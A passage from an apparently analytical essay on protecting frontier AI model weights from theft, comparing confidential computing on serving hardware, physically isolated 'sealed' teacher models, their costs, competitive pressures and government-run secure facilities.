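A developer can sell through another company's cloud and keep the weights on infrastructure it controls, though it may rent that infrastructure. Customers give up little. Foundry customers who use Anthropic's hosting can't choose to keep processing in the United States, but they get some features that Azure hosting lacks. Concentrating the copies of the weights costs the developer far less than sealing the model, because it keeps its sales. However, the machines that hold the weights still have to accept requests from outside.

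Restricting who can use a model also achieves little if anyone can buy access to the same weights under another name. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5 to all customers, and a thief who copied its weights from a server would have the same model as Mythos 5, without the software that screens requests to Fable.

Research inside the company can create yet more copies, such as those that Thiergart said were still on some researchers' laptops in 2025.

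### Guarding the serving copies instead

A developer that wants to keep its sales can try to protect the weights on the serving machines with confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this would work:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the cloud.
2. The serving program starts in a protected environment, which even the machine's operating system can't read.
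3. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the program.
4. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only to the approved program.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and answers requests.

Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly if the software is set up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same eight-chip B200 server with the protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. A sparse model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 per cent of its output on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent.

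Software without the right adjustments lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance, because encryption slows communication far more than calculation. With encryption, each instruction the CPU sent to an accelerator took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per decoding step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the program sent the whole step as one package, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

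Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but independent research on older chips supports their findings. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured losses of 4 to 8 per cent on H100s. The losses shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200.

A very large model may lose more, because encrypting the traffic between chips takes time and a sparse model spread over 72 chips creates much more traffic than one on four. Asad and Grunseid didn't test models that span several servers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two models and found that the larger one could reach its maximum load with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

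Even so, the lost output costs less than sealing the model. On the large system, the sparse model uses about 49 million accelerator-hours a year. If it loses 3 per cent of its output, the developer needs 1.5 million more hours, which cost $3 million in rent or $15 million in lost sales during a shortage. If badly configured software raises the loss to 40 per cent, the extra hours cost $65 million in rent or $325 million in lost sales. Sealing the same model costs $412 million to $578 million.

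But confidential computing provides weaker protection. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the ordinary processor to isolate their memory, and that chip makers don't promise to resist physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels require both protection against such attacks and encryption keys created and stored inside the protected environment. Confidential computing may be enough for a developer worried mainly about hackers or a curious cloud employee, but it isn't yet enough against a state that can get at the hardware.

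### What physical isolation costs

The teacher's four racks would cost about $4.6 million a year at $1.84 per chip-hour, SemiAnalysis's estimate for GB200. Confidential computing would add well under $1 million. A final training run for a student with 500 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens would cost about $12 million on the same racks, if they reached 40 per cent of their peak speed. Most of the assumed $100 million is therefore for experiments, buildings and people.

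The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues suggests why staff and buildings would be expensive. It bases its facilities on the standard that US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms. Entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time, and shielded cabinets stop the machines' signals from leaking out. Staff need intensive vetting before they can enter unescorted, and they work in pairs. Data from outside must wait in a separate area for automatic checks and human review. The same rule would presumably apply if a teacher scored billions of tokens written by a student on an outside network, and people could read only a tiny sample of them.

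Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about trade secrets, add that protecting against the strongest states could mean limiting remote work, travel and communication. Researchers with offers from several companies may not accept these limits. The developer would then have to pay them more or lose some of them, and a hardware budget would not account for either.

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that securing a whole AI company to SL5 would take about a third of its budget, but said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. A third of Anthropic's compute spending alone was about $3 billion in the first half of 2026. If isolation cost that much, it would outweigh every other term in the three cases. Sealing the model at one small site leaves fewer machines and people to protect, so a developer that needs SL5 can save money by doing it.

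A sealed teacher is also easier to switch off when a developer suspects a break-in. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that decisions about containing a break-in are harder because stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time. Stopping a public service also cuts off customers, while pausing an isolated teacher for a week does no harm beyond delaying the student model.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Thiergart and colleagues say that secure buildings and new chip features take years to plan. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare early enough that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that starts planning only after it has trained a dangerous model will probably have no suitable place to keep it.

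### When a rival sells its best model

The analysis so far assumes that customers who refuse the student withdraw only their spending on the large model. In practice, they might take all their business to a rival that still sells its best model, just as outages drove some of Anthropic's customers to competitors.

Suppose the customers who leave also spend $480 million a year on the developer's smaller models, twice what they spent on the large one. During a shortage, others buy the freed capacity, so the developer loses nothing more at first. When chips are plentiful, the developer loses that revenue and saves only $96 million in rent, so the cost of sealing the model on the large system rises from $578 million to about $960 million. Even in a shortage, some of the loss may appear only later, since the customers who left may not return when the shortage ends.

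This is a version of what Nevo calls a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind unless its competitors do the same. Ladish makes the same point and expects some companies to underinvest in it even if others act responsibly.

One reply is that the developer only has to make customers wait until the student is ready. If the student matches the teacher and sells at the same price, the developer loses revenue only during the wait. In the sparse cases, each week of waiting costs up to $10 million in revenue, while a GB200 rack costs about $1.2 million a year. The developer should therefore buy as many isolated racks as it can use to finish sooner, but this conflicts with keeping the teacher on only a few machines.

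Frequent releases make even a short wait costly. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Fable every 10 to 12 weeks. If writing the training text takes 12 weeks, as in the earlier workload estimate, a rival working at that pace will already be selling its next model when the student is ready. The reply is stronger if the student needs little new text, or if customers care more about price than about having the latest model. If Astra taught OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out soon after it, the wait can be short. However, Sol's much lower price suggests that a student might bring in less revenue.

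Rules that applied to every leading developer would help more. If they all had to seal models above a certain level of ability, customers who wanted something better than a student model couldn't get it from a competitor. Most would stay, and developers might be able to charge more for their students. The rules would have to cover foreign companies and those that publish their weights, such as Moonshot, or customers could switch to them.

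Developers would also compete to make student models as close to their teachers as possible. That would be good for customers, but it would reduce the protection that sealing offers. A workable rule would need a limit on what the served models can do, and somebody would have to test them. It would also need inspectors, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is serving its largest model.

The government could instead pay for security. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in it partly because they suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, so competition isn't the only cause to expect. He proposes small pilot sites, led by the US defence or energy department, that could run models but not pretrain them. Later, the government would own full-scale SL5 facilities and operate them with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

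The pilot sites would suit a sealed teacher well, since most of its work is reading and writing text. Nevo suggests also using them as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need protection. But free use of such a site would remove at most $100 million from the cost of sealing the model on the large system, leaving $312 million to $478 million in lost sales. To cover those losses, the government would have to compensate the developer or become a large customer of the sealed model. Nevo expects the pilot sites to do sensitive work for government clients. That would bring in revenue without opening the model to the public, but the teacher would again be serving customers, though only from inside the guarded building.
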